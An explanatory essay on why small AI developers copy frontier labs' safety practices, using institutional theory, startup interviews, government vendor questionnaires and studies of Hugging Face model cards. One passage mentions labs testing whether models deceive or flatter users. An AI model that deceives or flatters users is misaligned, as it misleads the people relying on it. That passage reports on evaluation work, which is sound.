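# When small AI developers copy the safety practices of frontier labs

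## Why organisations imitate, and how to tell whether a copied practice fits

A few companies, known as frontier labs, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Over the past several years, these labs have developed a shared set of safety practices. They train their models to refuse requests that could lead to serious harm, and they publish acceptable use policies, which list what customers may not do with a model. Before a release, they have people attack the model to find out how it fails, a practice called red-teaming. With a major release, they publish a system card, a long report on the tests they ran and the safeguards they added. Several have also published a frontier safety framework, a plan for finding out whether a model has catastrophic abilities (such as giving real help with a biological weapon) and for responding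 if it does.

Much smaller developers, from startups with a few dozen staff to individuals who modify downloaded models at home, now use versions of these practices. Copying lets a small team use methods that a lab spent years working out. But the labs shaped each practice around their own models, customers and staff, so one that works at a company with thousands of employees may be less effective at a company with six, or may have no effect there while looking the same from outside. Sociologists have debated this kind of copying since the 1970s, mostly in relation to schools, hospitals and large corporations. Their work helps to explain why organisations copy and how a copied practice can fail to serve its original purpose.

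### What a small developer controls

Small developers differ a good deal in which parts of an AI system they control. A startup that trains its own model chooses the training data, how the model should behave, and whether outsiders get the trained parameters (the weights) or only access through a website.

A fine-tuner starts from an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, and trains it further on a smaller set of data, such as medical questions or role-play. Many fine-tuners then upload the result for others to download. Those users run the model on their own machines, so the fine-tuner never sees what they type.

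Other companies don't train models but build products on one that another firm runs, paying for its answers to their users' questions. They write the standing instructions that the model receives with each question, and they know who their users are.

| | Startup training its own model | Fine-tuner who uploads weights | Company building on another firm's model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original training data | Yes | No | No |
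| Further training | Yes | Yes, until upload | Only what the supplier offers |
| Standing instructions and documents shown to the model | Yes, if it hosts the model | No | Yes |
| User accounts and logs | Yes, if it hosts the model | No | Yes |
| Power to withdraw the model | Yes, if it hosts the model | No, once people have copies | Can close its own product |

Many developers fit two of these descriptions. A startup might download open weights, fine-tune them and host the result behind a login, so it has both weights and logs. A safety practice needs something to act on. A developer can't ban an abusive customer if no one has an account, and it can't remove dangerous material from training data that another company collected two years ago.

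### Threat models

A threat model describes who or what could cause harm through a system, what the harm would be, how it would happen, and who would suffer it. For example, millions of strangers can ask a frontier lab's general assistant about anything, and it can explain a great deal of biology. The lab therefore worries, among other things, that someone who wants to make a pathogen will ask it for help with the steps where they are stuck. The victims would be people who had never used the product.

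A startup might sell law firms a tool for searching their own contracts, used by a few hundred lawyers with named accounts. The tool might show one client's papers to a lawyer who has no right to see them, or make up a clause that someone then relies on. Either error would harm the clients, even if nobody intended it.

Checking permissions on every search would help those clients, but teaching the model to refuse questions about pathogens does nothing for them. The pathogen risk isn't quite zero, because a lawyer could type such a question into the search box and the underlying model might answer, but someone who wanted that information would have easier places to ask.

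A company's size is a poor guide here, though. A small company with a narrow model trained on biological data could face a worse pathogen problem than a much larger company with a chatbot for booking flights.

### Three pressures toward sameness

If the contract-search startup nonetheless publishes a policy on biological weapons, it probably does so for some reason other than its own threat model. *The Iron Cage Revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 1983, reprinted 2000) gives the best-known account of why organisations in the same line of work look so much alike. It argues that the state and the professions had replaced the market as the main cause, and that managers who tried to change their organisations, each acting rationally, made them more alike. The older explanation, which Boxenbaum and Jonsson (2017) trace back to Max Weber in *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, was efficiency.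 On that view, organisations with the same task look for the structure that suits it and arrive at the same one, or competition eliminates those that don't. DiMaggio and Powell called the process they described institutional isomorphism and divided it into three types.

Coercive pressure comes from someone with power over the organisation. The state is the standard example, but customers can exert it too, for instance by accepting only suppliers certified by a standards body. A hospital group might refuse to buy an AI startup's transcription tool until it has seen a red-team report. The startup could produce one without testing for anything that could go wrong in a hospital, and the hospital's purchasing office may not be able to tell.

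Mimetic pressure arises from uncertainty, when an organisation that doesn't know what to do copies one that seems to know. A founder who has to write a safety document by Friday, and has never seen one from a company her size, might open a famous lab's system card and keep the headings. The studies that Boxenbaum and Jonsson review found that organisations copy most from those they regard as similar to themselves, and from those they regard as successful or prestigious. A small developer may find that no similar company has published anything, and so copy a prestigious lab instead.

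Normative pressure is the sense, usually learned through a profession, that a certain way of working is the proper one. For example, an engineer who ran red-team tests at a frontier lab joins a startup and sets up the same tests because that is what careful people in the field do. This differs from copying a practice because someone required it or because the startup didn't know what else to do.

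Mimetic and professional influences are hard to tell apart in practice. Boxenbaum and Jonsson describe a 2009 study in which Still and Strang followed an elite bank's efforts to learn from other firms. The bank copied highly prestigious firms, which looks mimetic. It also copied firms from which it had recruited executives, which looks at least partly like professional influence. If a startup full of former frontier-lab employees copied those labs' practices, the influence would be just as hard to classify.

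None of the pressures depends on the practice working, which is why DiMaggio and Powell could argue that organisations may grow more alike without becoming more effective. They took the spread of a practice as only weak evidence that it works, but did not claim that copied practices fail.

Evidence for the theory is mixed. A meta-study by Heugens and Lander, cited by Boxenbaum and Jonsson, found that all three pressures do make organisations more alike. But most researchers have tracked how a practice spreads without checking whether the organisations ended up similar, and some who did check got results that fit the theory less well. Kraatz and Zajac found that American college programmes became less alike as the field matured, because colleges also had to compete for students. Ashworth, Boyne and Delbridge found a high degree of isomorphism among British public bodies when they measured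 compliance with outside pressure, but much less when they measured convergence on a common practice. Boxenbaum and Jonsson conclude that, after three decades of work, it is still hard to determine how well the evidence supports the theory.

They also note that imitation has drawn more research than coercion or professional norms, perhaps because it suits the field's preferred statistical methods. The literature may well therefore make imitation look more dominant than it is. Beckert (2010) wants theorists to explain both why a model common in one setting appears in another and why it sometimes doesn't. Among AI developers, startups that considered a frontier lab's practice and didn't adopt it are also part of the evidence, though they are harder to find.

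### Structures adopted for legitimacy

*Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) argues that modern societies have many ready-made ideas about what a proper organisation has, such as a personnel department, a research unit or a safety programme. Meyer and Rowan call these ideas myths because people take such structures for granted as the right means to an end, regardless of the evidence about their results. The term does not imply that the ideas are false. An organisation that adopts these structures gains legitimacy, and with it money, staff commitment and a better chance of survival. An organisation that leaves them out is easier to accuse of negligence.

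"Institutionalized Organizations: Formal Structure as Myth and Ceremony" gives the example of a No Smoking sign. The sign is meant to stop people smoking, but it also has legal standing, so a building's owner needs it to avoid charges of negligence whether or not anyone enforces it. Another example is the economic analysis that a company commissions for a plan and that "no one may read, understand, or believe". The analysis still reassures investors, and if the plan fails, managers can cite it to show that they acted prudently. An AI startup's published safety policy can likewise reassure a buyer who never opens it and give the company something to cite if things go wrong.

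Meyer and Rowan expected this kind of conformity to matter most where output is hard to judge. A factory that makes bad bolts soon gets complaints, but bad teaching may go unnoticed, so the public relies on signs that a school is a real one, such as certified teachers and recognised courses. AI safety work seems similarly hard to judge. When no disaster follows a release, an outsider can't tell whether the safeguards prevented one or whether none would have happened anyway, so buyers and journalists judge the company by whether it has the usual documents.

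In the same paper, Meyer and Rowan gave an early account of the problem of fit. They observed that general rules often don't suit particular situations. A conventional treatment, for example, may make little sense for a particular patient. The organisation then needs the rule to maintain its standing but can't sensibly follow it in its work.

Meyer and Rowan argued that when an organisation's formal structure conflicts with the demands of its work, it can separate the two, which they called decoupling. The organisation keeps the structure, lets people do their jobs as the work requires, and avoids checking too closely whether the structure governs the work. Hospitals, for example, count the patients they treat and take less interest in how many they cure. Outsiders accept credentials at face value.

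"Institutionalized Organizations" (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) does not dismiss formal programmes adopted for legitimacy as a sham. People who commit themselves to such a programme often work hard behind the scenes to make it work, and the paper does not judge whether these organisations are less effective on balance. The same caution is worth applying to AI startups, because a safety policy adopted for show can still give an employee who cares about safety something to hold the company to.

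### Two ways a practice can come apart

Meyer and Rowan described decoupling in which an organisation has a policy but doesn't carry it out. For example, a startup's usage policy may forbid harassment while nobody there reads the logs or answers complaints. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, called this policy–practice decoupling. They argued that it had drawn attention away from a more common and more consequential gap, means–ends decoupling, in which an organisation carries out its policy faithfully but doesn't get the result it wanted. The contract-search startup would have this problem if it tested its model on a public list of questions about weapons before every update, recorded the refusals and fixed the failures, but its tool kept showing lawyers documents they had no right to see.

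An auditor who asks for the logs will soon discover that nobody reads them, but will find the weapons tests in order even if they do little to prevent harm. Pressure to prove that they follow their own rules may make things worse, because it encourages companies to adopt rules that are easy to document, which may not be the rules that prevent harm.

Bromley and Powell wrote that under means–ends decoupling, organisations that try to monitor work whose results they can't see become more complicated internally, keep reforming themselves and often divert resources from their core goals. A frontier lab can absorb some of this burden. But if a company has only one engineer working on safety and that engineer spends a week on the wrong test, nobody works on the right one that week.

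Horneber (2025), in *Understanding the Implementation of Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Organizations*, reviewed research on responsible AI and found that both kinds of decoupling help explain why organisations struggle to implement their policies. According to the review, the people who build the systems play a key part, sometimes helping to put a policy into practice and sometimes hindering it.

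A gap between policy and practice can arise without anyone intending to deceive. *Faking It or Muddling Through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) drew on 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinational corporations. It found that firms under identical pressures departed from their policies in different ways and for different reasons. Where local units responded without coordination from the centre, some of the gaps were intentional and others emerged without a plan. Unplanned gaps seem at least as likely at a tiny startup, where the person who wrote the policy may have left and nobody else knows that it requires a monthly review.

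According to the studies that Boxenbaum and Jonsson collect, organisations decouple more when someone forces a practice on them, when they distrust whoever is forcing it, and when they doubt that it works. They decouple less when a party that cares about the practice can watch them. In one of those studies, Westphal and Zajac found that firms that were late to adopt long-term pay plans for their chief executives, and did so more because of outside pressure than their own needs, were less likely to put the plans into effect. If AI developers behave like the organisations in these studies, a startup that adopts a safety practice because a customer insisted will follow it most reliably when the customer comes back to check.

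### When resemblance is not imitation

If a small developer's model declines a request in almost the same words as a frontier lab's model, the developer may have copied the lab's policy. The similarity can also arise in several other ways, some of which don't involve a decision by anyone.

The two models may come from the same earlier model. A developer who fine-tunes an open-weight model inherits whatever refusals the original developer trained into it. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, has a similar effect, because the new model learns any refusals in those outputs. To check, a researcher can give the same requests to the original model and the fine-tuned one, and search the fine-tuning data for refusals. If the original already refused and the new data contain no refusals, the fine-tuner inherited the behaviour.

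Developers' documents can match because a platform supplied the template. A website that hosts models may give every uploader the same headings, as happens with model cards (short documents on a model's uses and limits). Matching headings are then poor evidence of copying, and the text under them is more informative. Comparing uploads from before and after the template appeared, or looking at developers who publish elsewhere, also helps.

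A law may also require everyone to adopt the practice. DiMaggio and Powell would count that as coercive pressure, so it is still isomorphism, but the small developer is obeying a legislature and may never have looked at a frontier lab. The law is the likely cause if companies it covers adopt the practice shortly before it takes effect and similar companies it doesn't cover do not.

Borrowing can also be sensible, because two companies with the same problem may need the same solution, and one may have found it first. Meyer and Rowan accepted that organisations come to resemble their surroundings partly for such practical reasons, and they thought the practical and ceremonial explanations were compatible. A developer that borrowed thoughtfully should have changed the practice to suit its product, dropped the parts that didn't apply, and perhaps tested whether it worked. The clearest signs of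 thoughtless copying are mistakes, such as a four-person company's policy that refers cases to a review board the company doesn't have, because somebody pasted the text from another company's policy.

A startup's late adoption of a safety policy is, on its own, weak evidence of its motive. In 1983 Tolbert and Zucker proposed that early adopters of a practice want the efficiency it brings and that later ones mostly want the legitimacy, which would make timing a general test of motive. But Kennedy and Fiss found in 2009 that early and late adopters alike hoped for both, as Boxenbaum and Jonsson report.

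Better evidence comes from the decision itself. Schneiberg and Clemens (2006) favour studying how people argued over the alternatives and justified their choice. For an AI developer, that would mean meeting notes, drafts, public discussion threads or a record of rejected options, which small companies rarely publish. Interviews can fill part of the gap. Winecoff and Watkins (2022), in *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence*, used them to ask startup entrepreneurs about outside pressures. But people aren't always good judges of why they did something, and in many cases several causes will have been at work and nobody can say how much each contributed.

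### Four questions about fit

Fortunately, whether a practice fits doesn't depend on why the developer adopted it. A founder who copied a lab's test in a panic may have copied exactly the right test, and a founder who thought hard about it may have chosen badly. Judging the fit takes four questions, which apply to any practice:

1. Which harm did the practice address where it began?
2. Can that harm arise through the small developer's product?
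3. Does the developer have the means the practice depends on, such as logs, accounts and expert staff?
4. Which likely harm does the practice leave out?

For example, a frontier lab forbids people to use its assistant to write malicious software, watches for attempts and closes the accounts of those who persist. It does this to prevent criminals from getting expert programming help.

A fine-tuner who uploads a coding model might copy the rule against criminal use into the model's licence. A criminal can certainly download the model and use it to write harmful code, but the fine-tuner has no accounts to close and can't see attempts to break the rule. The rule therefore amounts to a request, with some legal force against anyone the fine-tuner can identify and afford to sue. It also doesn't cover a more likely problem than crime, which is that the model gives honest programmers code with security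 holes.

The contract-search startup, by contrast, could copy the same rule and enforce it immediately with little effort, because it has named accounts and full logs. But the rule would have little effect, since hardly anyone will try to write malicious software through a tool for searching contracts. It also wouldn't address the risk of one client's papers leaking to the wrong lawyer.

To judge whether a harm is relevant to its product, a developer can ask how much the product adds to what a person could already do with tools that anyone can get, how many people are likely to try, and how bad the result would be. This is more useful than asking whether the harm "can arise", because almost any harm can arise through almost any language model if someone tries hard enough. For the gravest harms, even a small addition may deserve attention, and a developer that can't estimate that addition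 might reasonably keep a precaution that looks excessive.

A startup with a small staff may still be able to carry out a copied safety practice with outside help. It can rent a filtering service, hire testers for a week, or rely on its model supplier's safeguards, provided it has checked that they cover its own use. But it usually has to learn for itself about its users and what they do with the product on an ordinary day.

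A practice that fits badly today may still be worth having. The startup may grow into it, and customers can compare products more easily when every company reports in the same form. A poor fit also matters little if adopting the practice took an afternoon. It matters more when the practice takes up time needed to address a harm it doesn't cover, or when a buyer sees the familiar document and stops asking questions. The harm left out is the hardest of the four things to establish, because a developer can learn what a practice was for from a frontier lab's documents but has to examine its own product to find out what the practice misses.

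## How AI startups respond to outside pressure

Winecoff and Watkins studied which outside pressures shape how startup founders build and talk about AI, and when founders give in to them. They interviewed 23 people at 20 American startups that had raised less than $50 million or had not gone past a Series B, usually the second large round of investment. Seven interviewees worked in healthcare, and the rest in fields such as business analytics, fitness and agriculture. The researchers recruited interviewees through mailing lists, Slack groups, direct messages and personal contacts. When privacy law, medical regulation and funding kept coming up, they looked for more startups with experience of those issues.

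Both researchers first read 11 transcripts closely, tagged passages in the founders' own words and settled on five themes: hype about AI, scientific legitimacy, the need for money and clients, regulation, and personal values. They then coded all 23 transcripts by theme. They talked through disagreements but didn't measure how often two coders agreed independently. They warn that the sample doesn't represent AI startups in general, and that they hadn't reached the point where further interviews turn up nothing new.

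### Five responses

Oliver, the organisational theorist whose framework Winecoff and Watkins used, argued that organisations choose among five responses to pressure, from full compliance to trying to take control of whoever is applying it. Theories of isomorphism, by contrast, can make organisations sound passive.

| Response | What the organisation does | Example from the interviews |
| --- | --- | --- |
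| Acquiescence | Conforms | A founder looked first at venture capital because that is what founders are told to do |
| Compromise | Balances conflicting demands or complies in part | A founder tried to raise money only from investors who shared the company's values |
| Avoidance | Disguises the fact that it doesn't conform | Founders marketed their products as "AI" while privately thinking the term meant little |
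| Defiance | Openly rejects the demand | A founder filled the product's website with scientific references, though most marketers advised against it |
| Manipulation | Tries to co-opt or control the source of the pressure | No clear example |

Winecoff and Watkins apply only the labels "avoidance" and "defiance", so the first two examples fit less closely. Manipulation may be missing because a company with ten employees can do little to change what investors expect.

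Oliver predicted more resistance where outsiders want contradictory things or where conforming brings little benefit. The interviews mostly support this, and also suggest that resistance depends on having alternatives. Some founders avoided venture capital because they could raise money from the public through crowdfunding. One who could afford to decline an investor's money called being able to do so a luxury. A startup with only one interested customer has no alternative to fall back on, and will probably supply whatever safety document that customer wants.

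### Hype outside, rigour inside

Founders told Winecoff and Watkins that many investors and clients either couldn't judge an AI system or didn't care to. When two founders pitched the science behind their products, investors dismissed the products as school or science projects, so the founders learned to talk the way investors expected.

One founder felt obliged to report accuracy of at least 90%, because people see the nine and don't ask what the figure measures. If the model fell short on top-three accuracy, which counts an answer as right when it is among the model's three best guesses, the founder could report top-five accuracy instead, raising the score without improving the model. Another founder had trained a model on deliberately varied data so that it would hold up in real use, but it then looked less accurate than competitors' models trained on more uniform data.

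Inside their companies, founders described selecting data carefully, checking that their systems measured what they were meant to, and asking academics to validate the results. Their practice was better than their sales pitch, whereas decoupling usually means that a respectable policy hides poor practice. Exaggerated claims satisfied investors and left engineers free to work properly. A founder who had made the engineering match the pitch would have ended up with a worse model.

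This is a surprising result and I would not lean on it too hard.

Nobody inspected the models, and founders had some reason to sound scientific when talking to university researchers. The arrangement also protects the engineering better than the customer, who still chooses a product by an inflated score. Similarly, a reader can't tell from a thin, copied system card whether the developer tested its model carefully or not at all.

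### Privacy law and medical regulators

Most founders supported privacy rules, and some protected users' data before any strict law applied to them. One had stayed out of markets with tougher rules, such as the European Union, but expected that to work only for a while.

Founders were much less happy with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medical devices in the United States, including those that use AI. All but one of the founders who discussed its rules found the process legally or financially difficult. One company gave up products that its founder thought could save lives, partly because of the cost of approval, and switched to more profitable ones. Others worked in regulatory grey areas and published their results in journals to show that their models could be trusted. Still, founders accepted that patients needed protection, and one said that customers cared more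 about FDA approval than about statistics.

Winecoff and Watkins offer two explanations for why founders complied more willingly with privacy rules than with FDA requirements. Founders may already have believed in the privacy rules, which Oliver's theory predicts would make them more willing to comply. Or the reason may be cost, since privacy rules apply to everyone in much the same way, while each FDA approval takes expertise that a startup has to buy. The interviews aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. If it is cost, a cheap and standard safety practice should spread among startups even where founders have no strong feelings about it.

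### A survey of startups with AI principles

In *Ethical AI Development* (2022), Bessen, Impink and Seamans put similar questions to a larger group. Between January and March 2021 they contacted 3,790 AI startups around the world, most listed in the business database Crunchbase, and 225 (6%) replied. Their main tables cover 160 firms with an average of 36 employees. Of these, 58% said they had a set of ethical AI principles.

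Principles are easy to write, so the survey also asked whether firms had ever given anything up because of theirs. Of the 160 firms, 23% had turned down business because of their principles, 21% had stopped using some training data and 7% had dismissed an employee. More than half of the firms with principles had done at least one of these things. These answers suggest that the principles affected many firms' decisions, but the firms were reporting on themselves, and some might have dropped the data or turned down the business anyway.

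After adjustments for size, location and who had answered the survey, startups that worked with another technology firm to get data were 23 percentage points more likely to have principles. Startups that had already put staff or other resources into complying with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), or had deleted data because of it, were 24 points more likely to have them. The startups with data partners were also 23 points more likely to have turned down business on principle.

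The abstract of *Ethical AI Development* lists startups funded by institutional investors as a third group more likely to have principles, but the regressions don't really support this. On its own, such funding was associated with a 25-percentage-point lower chance of having principles. A positive effect appears only for firms that had both institutional investors and funding from before the end of 2019, and it is statistically weak. Even for those firms, the coefficients add up to a chance about 17 points lower than for firms with neither.

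Each link may not fit just one of the three pressures. A partner that controls the data could exert coercive pressure by demanding principles, or normative pressure by passing on its own norms through training programmes for startups. Impink (2024) later pointed out that a startup's biased AI may be a risk to its larger partner, which would give the partner a motive to apply pressure. The GDPR is coercive, but it doesn't require a company to write AI principles, so its influence would have to be indirect. For example, a startup that has hired someone to handle privacy can have that person write the principles too.

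Bessen and colleagues accept that the causation could run the other way, because large firms may prefer partners that already have principles. A third factor could produce both, since a startup handling patients' records has reasons to worry about privacy law and about ethics. The researchers also concluded that startups often follow norms created by large technology firms, which would be direct evidence of imitation. But the published questions don't cover where a firm's principles came from or what they contain.

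Both of these 2022 studies came out before ChatGPT and before system cards became common. Neither covered system cards, red-teaming or frontier safety frameworks. They are evidence about how startups behave under pressure, but they don't show which of the frontier labs' current practices startups have adopted.

### Questionnaires from buyers

*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines how AI vendors respond to a form from government customers. The form is used by the GovAI Coalition, a group of American state and local governments. It has 23 open questions about an AI product, and vendors usually have to complete it to join the coalition. The researchers scored 39 completed forms and interviewed 19 people, nine of whom worked for vendors. Eight of those nine were at firms with 50 people or fewer.

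Vendors were best at explaining what their product was for. Of the 39 forms, 21 gave no performance results, though 18 of those mentioned some measure without a number. Twenty-two forms received the lowest score on training data. When asked about performance, one vendor reported how much time its product saved on writing reports, which doesn't show whether the reports are correct.

Many vendors did this because the coalition publishes completed forms in a searchable registry, and they saw the form as advertising. Some feared that competitors would read their answers. Others had built on another company's model and could not find out what it was trained on, so an honest answer would have been blank. The form assumes that the vendor made the whole system, so it suits frontier labs far better than these vendors.

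Buyers who can't learn much from a startup's answers often rely instead on security certificates, such as SOC 2 and ISO certificates. These cover how a company runs its security, so a firm can hold one even if its chatbot gives residents wrong advice. One participant in the interviews for *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) objected to using ISO 27001 for AI at all, because it assesses a system at a single point in time. Another said that customers were asking more about security but that the company's model and security systems hadn't changed. The systems may already have been good enough, or the questions may have been easy to answer without changing anything.

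The form did help when buyers used it to start a conversation with the vendor. A city privacy specialist told Kuehnert and colleagues about a vendor that gave an imperfect answer because it trusted the city not to use the answer against it. A buyer who reads that humans review every output can ask who the reviewers are and what they check.

### Why policies fail inside companies

Once a company has a policy, the practitioners who push to carry it out, whom Horneber calls institutional entrepreneurs, often struggle. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) found in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* that technology companies reorganised their teams so often that ethics workers lost the knowledge and relationships they relied on, and that people who raised ethical problems took a considerable personal risk.

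*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. More than 120 reported that companies often gave responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development. Startups found this work harder to do than large technology companies did, because they had to concentrate on surviving. Earlier studies found principles that engineers ignored, while recent ones describe compulsory checklists and internal audits. Much of the evidence for this progress comes from leading firms.

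A startup has the advantage that the founder who writes the policy can often change the product the same afternoon, without having to persuade a committee. Winecoff and Watkins thought startups might be an ideal place to introduce ethical practices because founders' early choices tend to last.

### The case for copying

For a startup with no safety team and no time, copying a frontier lab's safety practices looks like a sensible way to start. Practitioners in the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed praised shared software for testing fairness because it saved them from building everything themselves. Some said a Google guidebook had shown them risks to customers that they had missed. Most of the startups using deep learning in Winecoff and Watkins's sample already built on models that universities and large companies had trained. Reusing a good set of safety tests seems just as reasonable,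 since it lets a small company benefit from what others have learned from their mistakes.

Customers also give startups a good reason to copy standard documents. A buyer may expect a familiar document, and providing it can win a contract the startup needs to survive. Standard documents should also make products easier to compare, but shared headings aren't enough. In the GovAI forms, no vendor reported results on a public dataset, so a buyer with two completed forms still couldn't tell which product was more accurate. To make that comparison possible, startups would have to copy the test itself.

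Borrowed guidance often doesn't match the borrower's work. Deng and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of more than 1,000 executives whose companies struggled to apply guidelines from major technology firms, largely because the guidelines didn't correspond to particular stages of development. They also cite a study in which practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding what they meant. Yet small developers often know well what goes wrong with their own products. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) reports that developers asked about "AI safety" answered with concrete technical failures.

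Copying can also harm the field as a whole. Johnson argues in *The Responsible AI Cage* that when every organisation adopts similar principles and advisory boards, nobody is left doing something different to learn from when the usual approach stops working. The essay relies on anecdotes, but the worry is reasonable, and it applies much more to copied judgements about what matters than to copied tools. A startup can borrow a lab's testing software and reporting format and still use them to test for and report the failures its own customers have complained about.

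## Model cards on Hugging Face

The model card is the easiest to study of the documents that a small developer might borrow from a larger one, because so many are public. Hugging Face is a website where anyone can upload a trained model for others to download. Each model has its own page, and the card is the text that the uploader puts there. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, counted more than 2.6 million public models on the site in February 2026. Some came from companies like Google and Meta, others from people working alone.

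### From a two-page form to the system card

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed the model card. Eight of its nine authors worked at Google. The paper responded to faults that were found only after companies had released their models. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face, and she and others then showed that such systems made disproportionately many errors on groups such as darker-skinned women. Companies buying these systems had no document that warned them of such errors.

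"Model Cards for Model Reporting" proposed that every released model come with a record of one or two pages. The record has nine sections, which cover what the model is, what it is for, what might affect its performance, how the developer tested it and on what data, the results, and any ethical concerns or caveats. The results are the most important part. Developers should report them separately for each relevant group of people, and for combinations of groups such as older men, because a model with good average results can still work badly for some people.

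One of the two sample cards describes a model that detects smiles in photographs of celebrities. When the model labelled someone as smiling, it was wrong much more often for older men than for other groups. The card rules out using the model to judge emotion, because the people who labelled the photographs relied on appearance alone.

Mitchell and colleagues expected developers to adapt the sections to their own models. They also warned that a card's value depends on its writer's integrity, because they saw no near-term way to standardise cards strictly enough to prevent misleading ones.

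*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Hugging Face took up model cards after Mitchell, one of the format's designers, moved there from Google. DiMaggio and Powell would probably have called this normative pressure, since a professional brought the practice from one employer to another.

Hugging Face began by writing cards for popular models by hand, and *Unlocking Model Insights* (2023) reported that most other models had no card or an incomplete one. The company also published a guidebook and built a web tool for writing cards, both listed in *What's documented in AI?* (2024). The 2018 design inspired Hugging Face's guidelines, and *Automatic Generation of Model and Data Cards* (2024) derives seven standard sections from them, including one on bias and risks. The default template asks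 uploaders to detail the model's risks, but answering is optional.

*Blueprints of Trust* (2025) treats the model card as one part of a system card, which also describes the product around the model and its known weaknesses. OpenAI publishes system cards for its main models. Meta has published 22, many about the software that ranks posts on Facebook and Instagram, so a document called a system card doesn't necessarily include tests for catastrophic risk.

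*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) reviewed what five large developers had published about their models. OpenAI's document for GPT-5 reported red-teaming by several outside organisations, an assessment of biological risks, cybersecurity stress tests, and tests of whether the model deceives or flatters its users. Anthropic's document for Claude 4.5 added trials on simulated computer networks and studies of the model's internal workings. *AI Transparency Atlas* notes that documentation this thorough takes dedicated teams to evaluate safety, track where data came from and keep up with new versions.

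Someone who fine-tunes a model at home can copy the headings of a frontier lab's model card in minutes, but has no biologists or outside testers to produce the results that belong under them, and often doesn't know what data the original developer trained the model on. The easiest way to fill in those sections is to repeat the original developer's results. But those results describe the model before fine-tuning, which can change how it responds to harmful requests.

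### What 461,181 cards contain

For *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) collected every model card they could find on Hugging Face in July 2024. Of 765,973 models, 461,181 had one. They searched each card for sections on risks, limitations, bias, misuse and similar topics, then checked whether those sections contained anything.

| Cards on Hugging Face, July 2024 | Number | Share of all cards | Share of cards with a risk section |
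| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All cards | 461,181 | 100% | – |
| Cards with a risk-related section | 64,116 | 13.9% | 100% |
| Default prompt still in place | 52,983 | 11.5% | 82.6% |
| No real information for another reason, such as a pointer to another card | 1,465 | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| Real information about risks | 9,668 | 2.1% | 15.1% |
| Cards left after removing duplicate risk text | 2,672 | 0.6% | 4.2% |

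About one card in seven had a section on risk, but in five out of six of those, developers had left the template's request for information unanswered. Only about one card in fifty contained any information about the model's risks. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because the search could have missed discussions of risk under unusual headings.

Rao and colleagues also found that 96% of the risk sections were exact duplicates of one another. Most of the duplicated text is the unanswered prompt, so it is weak evidence that the uploaders imitated frontier labs. The headings came from a team at Google, but it was Hugging Face that borrowed them, and the uploaders accepted a default. Their cards are better evidence that a platform can supply a form and put the same headings on tens of thousands of pages without getting many people to write under them.

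Even with the empty templates excluded, the 9,668 informative cards contained only 2,672 different risk texts, so roughly 7,000 of them repeated a text found on another card. Rao and colleagues suspect that people who fine-tune a well-known model reuse its risk section. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) gives this some support, noting that cards for modified models often extend the original's card. Reuse can be reasonable, because if the original model makes up facts, the fine-tuned one probably does too. But the repeated text doesn't show whether anyone checked the fine-tuned model.

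In an October 2022 snapshot, 4,179 cards had real information about risks. The paper gives two different totals for cards with a risk section at that date, 4,546 and 5,546, so the informative share was either 92% or 75%. By July 2024, that share had fallen to 15%, because the number of informative cards had more than doubled but the number of empty ones had grown far faster.

Software seems to have written much of the standard text. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) examined 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and traced which ones developers had made from which others. On average, a modified model's card was about half as long as the card of the model it came from. About 30% of the modified models had cards with the phrase "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". The phrase appeared in the cards of fine-tuned models and adapters,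 which are small add-ons that change a model's behaviour, but not in those of merged models or compressed copies. The researchers infer that fine-tuning software libraries write these cards.

They also compared models' metadata, the short labels that record things like licence and language. Two fine-tuned versions of the same model had labels more similar to each other's than to the original's. The opposite would be more likely if fine-tuners mostly copied from the original. Shared tools or shared habits, such as working mainly in English, could explain the pattern.

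### Stated risks and recorded harms

Rao and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o to extract 37,401 mentions of risk from the informative cards and sort them into seven categories. In a sample of 50 risks, GPT-4o chose the same category as a human 84% of the time. They then applied the same categories to 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection built from news reports of harm involving AI.

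| Type of risk | Share of developers' mentions | Share of recorded incidents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44% | 27% |
| Failures and limitations of the system | 37% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 2% |

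Developers wrote mostly about faults they could find by trying the model themselves. Some warnings were specific enough to be useful. One developer mentioned trouble with texts longer than 128 tokens (roughly a hundred words), and another mentioned a bias "toward anime female characters". Others wrote only that a model makes mistakes, or that it "is not immune from issues that plague modern large language models".

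The model cards contained much less about people who use a model to deceive others. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone made up 15% of the incidents. In one, criminals used deepfake videos to cheat immigrants in Canada out of thousands of dollars. The developer of one text-to-video model listed the risk that it "outputs realistic faces", but did not describe what someone might do with them.

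This difference could arise even if developers judge their own models accurately. Many of the incidents, such as a warehouse robot bursting a can of bear spray, are unrelated to anything on Hugging Face. Someone who uploads a model for sorting customer reviews also has little reason to warn about deepfakes. In addition, the developers' column includes every copy of repeated text. If a thousand fine-tuners keep the original card's warning about bias, that warning adds a thousand mentions, so the percentages partly reflect the contents of a few widely copied cards.

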